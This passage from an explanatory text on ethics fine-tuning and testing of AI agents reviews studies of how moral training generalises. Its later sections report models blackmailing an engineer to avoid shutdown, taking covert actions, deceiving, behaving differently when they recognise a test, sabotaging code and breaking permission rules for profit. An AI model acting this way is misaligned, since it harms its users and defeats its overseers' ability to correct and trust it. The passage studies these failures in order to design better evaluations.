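This mistake would be hard to detect in the other games. Against the same opponent, always cooperating gives a higher average total than always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, and the same total in Bach or Stravinsky. In four of the five games, an agent that habitually cooperated would therefore do as well as one that had learned to maximise the total. Habitual cooperation also satisfies the deontological rule, which explains why the utilitarian agent followed that rule just as well as the agent trained on it.

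Tennant and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to cooperate because mutual cooperation is the best behaviour in the training game. A milk robot tuned only in rooms full of crying babies could fail in the same way, by learning to visit every baby.

### The same choice in a different format

Tennant and colleagues also swapped the meanings of the moves but kept their original names. The selfish agent kept choosing "action2", which now meant cooperation, so it appeared very moral. The moral agents appeared worse because they too stuck to the names they had learned.

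The position of the moves in the payoff table also mattered. Most agents behaved similarly when the researchers reversed only the rows or only the columns. When the researchers reversed both, the selfish agent again looked more cooperative than the moral ones.

The order of the moves weakens the deontological result. In the main tests of all five games, the cooperative move was in the first row of the table, so an agent could follow the rule perfectly by choosing the first move whenever its opponent had, without any grasp of cooperation. Some prompts mentioned a game but gave no payoffs, so neither move was more cooperative, yet the deontological agent still tended to pick the move with the lower number. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have learned to choose the first of two options.

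Changes of wording had a smaller effect when the payoffs were still stated. The agents made very similar choices when the same payoffs were written out in sentences. In another version, which stated no payoffs, the agents chose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for the flatmate to clean alone. Their choices were then closer to random, although the moral agents still leaned towards cooperation and the selfish agent towards defection.

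Business stories offer a harder test of the same kind. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a story about two technology companies, each of which can respect or violate its users' privacy. When 100 new users are available, each company gets 50 if both respect privacy. If only one company violates it, that company gets 75 and its rival gets 25. If both violate it, a scandal reduces the total to 60, and each gets 30.

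Backmann and colleagues gave nine language models this story and others like it. The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% to 76.3% across the models. Every model cooperated more in the moral stories than in a neutral version of the same games. GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced AMULED's scores, rose from 32.8% in the neutral version to 76.3% in the moral stories.

None of these models had gone through an ethics stage for this purpose, so the story alone changed their behaviour. If a tuned agent behaves well in such a story, the researchers still have to run the untuned model in the same story to see whether the tuning helped.

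### From games to agent work

*Pedagogical Games* (2026) tuned a language model on numerical games with no moral language, then tested it in interactive environments with unrelated content. As in the study by Tennant and colleagues, the moral rewards were written explicitly and did not come from human feedback. Harmful actions fell by up to 35%.

This happened only after training on iterated public goods games, and only when the complexity of the games matched the model's ability. In a public goods game, each of $N$ players starts with an amount $E$ and pays a contribution $c_i$ into a pool. The pool grows by a factor $a$ and everyone gets an equal share, so player $i$ ends up with

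$$p_i = E - c_i + \frac{a}{N}\sum_{j} c_j$$

With four players and $a = 2$, contributing one point brings the group two points but returns only half a point to the contributor. Each player therefore earns more by free-riding, although the group earns the most if everyone contributes.

Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not produce the improvement. The iterated prisoner's dilemma, which Tennant and colleagues used, is the standard game of that type, so this result is a reason for caution about training on it. One guess at the reason is that copying the other player's last move works well in a two-player game, while a public goods game requires the agent to consider a group. The condition about complexity suggests that a designer may have to try several training games before one works.

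Even an agent that transfers its skill well may not transfer its good conduct. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that this can happen because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way. They measure the complexity with a Lipschitz constant:

$$\text{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\|K(Q_1) - K(Q_2)\|}{\|Q_1 - Q_2\|}$$

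Here $Q$ describes a task and $K(Q)$ is the best controller for that task. A high constant means that a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour, so the right behaviour for a new task is harder to infer from old ones. For a class of simple linear systems, Slutzky and colleagues proved that the constant is often higher when the controller also has to withstand the worst possible disturbances.

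For example, if the milk moves by one cell, the milk robot's shortest route barely changes. But if the new cell is behind a sleeping baby, a robot that must avoid waking the baby may have to approach from the other side of the room.

Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. One agent flew a simulated quadcopter, and another was a language model that handled customer records. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The researchers conclude that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough and that a fundamentally different approach may be needed. For example, they suggest learning representations of tasks and safety that simplify the relationship between the two. However, their agents learned by imitation, and agents tuned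 on rewards may behave differently.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) tested whether the effect of safety feedback carried over to a new task in agents trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained one agent on a reporting task alone and another on the same task with safety feedback. The safety-trained agent committed no violations in 48 attempts at the reporting task under restricted permissions. The researchers then gave both agents a resource-allocation task that neither had trained on. Under restricted permissions, the agent trained without safety feedback committed profitable violations in 45.2% of 62 attempts, and the safety-trained agent did so in 27.4%.

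Safety training therefore helped on the new task, but the agent still broke the rules in more than a quarter of attempts, after a perfect record on the old one. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in rule-breaking runs from about 1 to 34 percentage points if we treat the two sets of attempts as independent samples.

### Safety training in large models

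AI companies train their largest models on much more varied material, which could help good conduct carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which it did not carry over far enough. Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents with tools, in situations where they could pursue their goals unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this training was sufficient for chat but not for acting as an agent.

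They then continued training Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar situations | 15% |
| The same situations, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of those explained answers | about 1% |
| Chats that advise a user who faces an ethical dilemma | about 1% |

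The advice chats differed most from the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools to act with. Training on them produced the same improvement as training on the larger set of explained answers, using about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations similar to the tests and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

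The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of topic. Claude revised each advice answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, only slightly lower than with no further training.

Like an ethics stage, these experiments continued training a finished model. But the model learned mostly from written answers instead of rewards, and Claude wrote the answers, so this too was stand-in feedback. The experiments offer a useful idea for AMULED, whose language model writes out its reasons before it scores each move. AMULED passes only the scores to the agent and discards the reasons.

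The anti-scheming experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research are closer to an added ethics stage. The researchers trained two existing reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and apply a short set of rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training covered only a narrow set of situations, in which the models had an incentive to break rules secretly. The tests also covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and other misconduct.

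According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), different researchers built the test environments independently, using different methods. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is strong evidence that narrow training can change behaviour in unfamiliar situations, though some serious failures remained.

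The effect was smaller in conversations that resembled ordinary use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. One possible reason for the difference is that the models recognised some of the artificial tests. After the training, the share of samples in which o3's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and the share for o4-mini rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. When the researchers removed these mentions from o3's reasoning, it took covert actions more often.

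Cases where o3 said it was being tested cannot explain the whole improvement, because they became only 2.2 percentage points more common while covert actions fell by 12.6 points. But a model may also recognise a test without saying so, and these experiments cannot measure that.

In a later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this training into a model's ordinary later training, then compared the model with another that had the same starting point and the same amount of computation. The model with the added training did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward.

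Training on health conversations alone also improved the model's conduct in other fields, and training with no health or science conversations improved its answers on health. This is the best evidence that rewards for good conduct can have broad effects, because the comparison model controls for the effect of extra training. It is weaker evidence for an ethics stage, because the model practised the traits at the same time as its other skills, rather than after them.

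A model's earlier training can also affect how an ethics stage generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models trained on different documents ended up with different values after identical alignment training. The same ethical score could therefore have different effects on two base policies, so a designer who changes the base policy should test the result again.

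Such documents do not always influence an agent's actions. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with stories about well-behaved AI systems and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effect of similar documents weakened as the tests moved away from the training material. On agentic tests, the researchers could not distinguish the models from one trained without the documents. The two studies used different documents, models and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

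### Later training and real use

Later training can also weaken an agent's good conduct. When Apollo Research gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini further training in skills such as coding, covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) also found that most of the effect of safety training survived later helpfulness training in agents that use tools. However, across all training set-ups, safer agents tended to be less helpful, and a linear fit accounted for 77% of the variation.

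Tests can also miss failures that appear in longer or less familiar work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud when they worked as autonomous agents. OpenAI let some staff use a model built for long-running tasks and observed failures that its earlier tests had not covered (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

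### A test protocol

The designer should decide on the tests before tuning begins and, if possible, ask someone outside the tuning team to build them. For the hospital robot, the tests might start with new ward layouts and go on to a new job, such as collecting laundry. The hardest could involve a hazard that never came up in tuning, such as a patient asleep in a corridor. The designer also needs separate practice tasks for choosing $\lambda$ and deciding when to stop, because using the test results for these choices would inflate the scores.

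Before using a test, the designer should work out how well a simple habit would score on it. In the games, the habits to check are "always cooperate" and "always choose the first option". If a habit scores as well as the ideal conduct, the test does not distinguish them and needs changing. Shuffling the names and positions of the actions prevents some habits from scoring well.

The frozen base policy is one control. A second control should get the same amount of tuning, with the same KL penalty, but on meaningless rewards. The designer can make these by picking at random from the real ethical scores each time the agent acts. Any change in this control comes from the extra training itself. If the real reward also penalises invalid answers, the control's reward should too. Otherwise the tuned agent could seem more ethical just because it has learned to give valid answers, which the untuned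 model in the study by Tennant and colleagues rarely did.

Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If the ethical score had no effect, all three tuned runs would still behave better than all three control runs one time in 20 by chance. With five runs of each, this would happen one time in 252. Testing a single run on thousands of cases would not replace the extra runs, because the same random seed would affect every case.

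The results should report task performance beside violations for the same episodes, because a hospital robot that never leaves its cupboard would harm nobody but make no deliveries. Some cases should also permit an action that is usually forbidden, to check that the robot takes it when it should. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* did this by testing agents under expanded permissions, where the safety-trained agent got more real work done than the other agent.

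Skill in moral judgement should be measured separately. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found that training a 27-billion-parameter model with moral rewards made its choices steadier under hostile instructions, while training with random rewards did not. However, the moral-reward training also cut the model's accuracy on a moral-judgement test from 78.0% to 66.5%.

An agent that uses language should be tested on each case twice, once by answering a question about it and once with tools that let it act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a test for money transfers, in which the prompts and rules stay the same and only the tools change. If the agent gives the right answer but takes the wrong action, it knows the rule, and teaching it more about the rule is unlikely to help.

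Human raters should then compare recordings of the tuned agent, the base policy and the meaningless-reward control without knowing which is which. At least five raters should judge each case, and none of them should have supplied feedback for the tuning. Raters may notice problems that nobody defined for the automatic detectors to count, such as the robot frightening patients without touching them.

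Finally, the designer should check whether the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. For a language-model agent, the designer can count how often its reasoning mentions being tested, remove those mentions and let the agent continue from the edited reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did. The designer should also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with recordings of its ordinary work, because some agents will recognise a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

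Even a small robot that cannot recognise a test may behave well only when some detail that was always present during fine-tuning, such as the colour of the floor, stays the same. The designer can check for this by changing such details one at a time and seeing whether the violations return.
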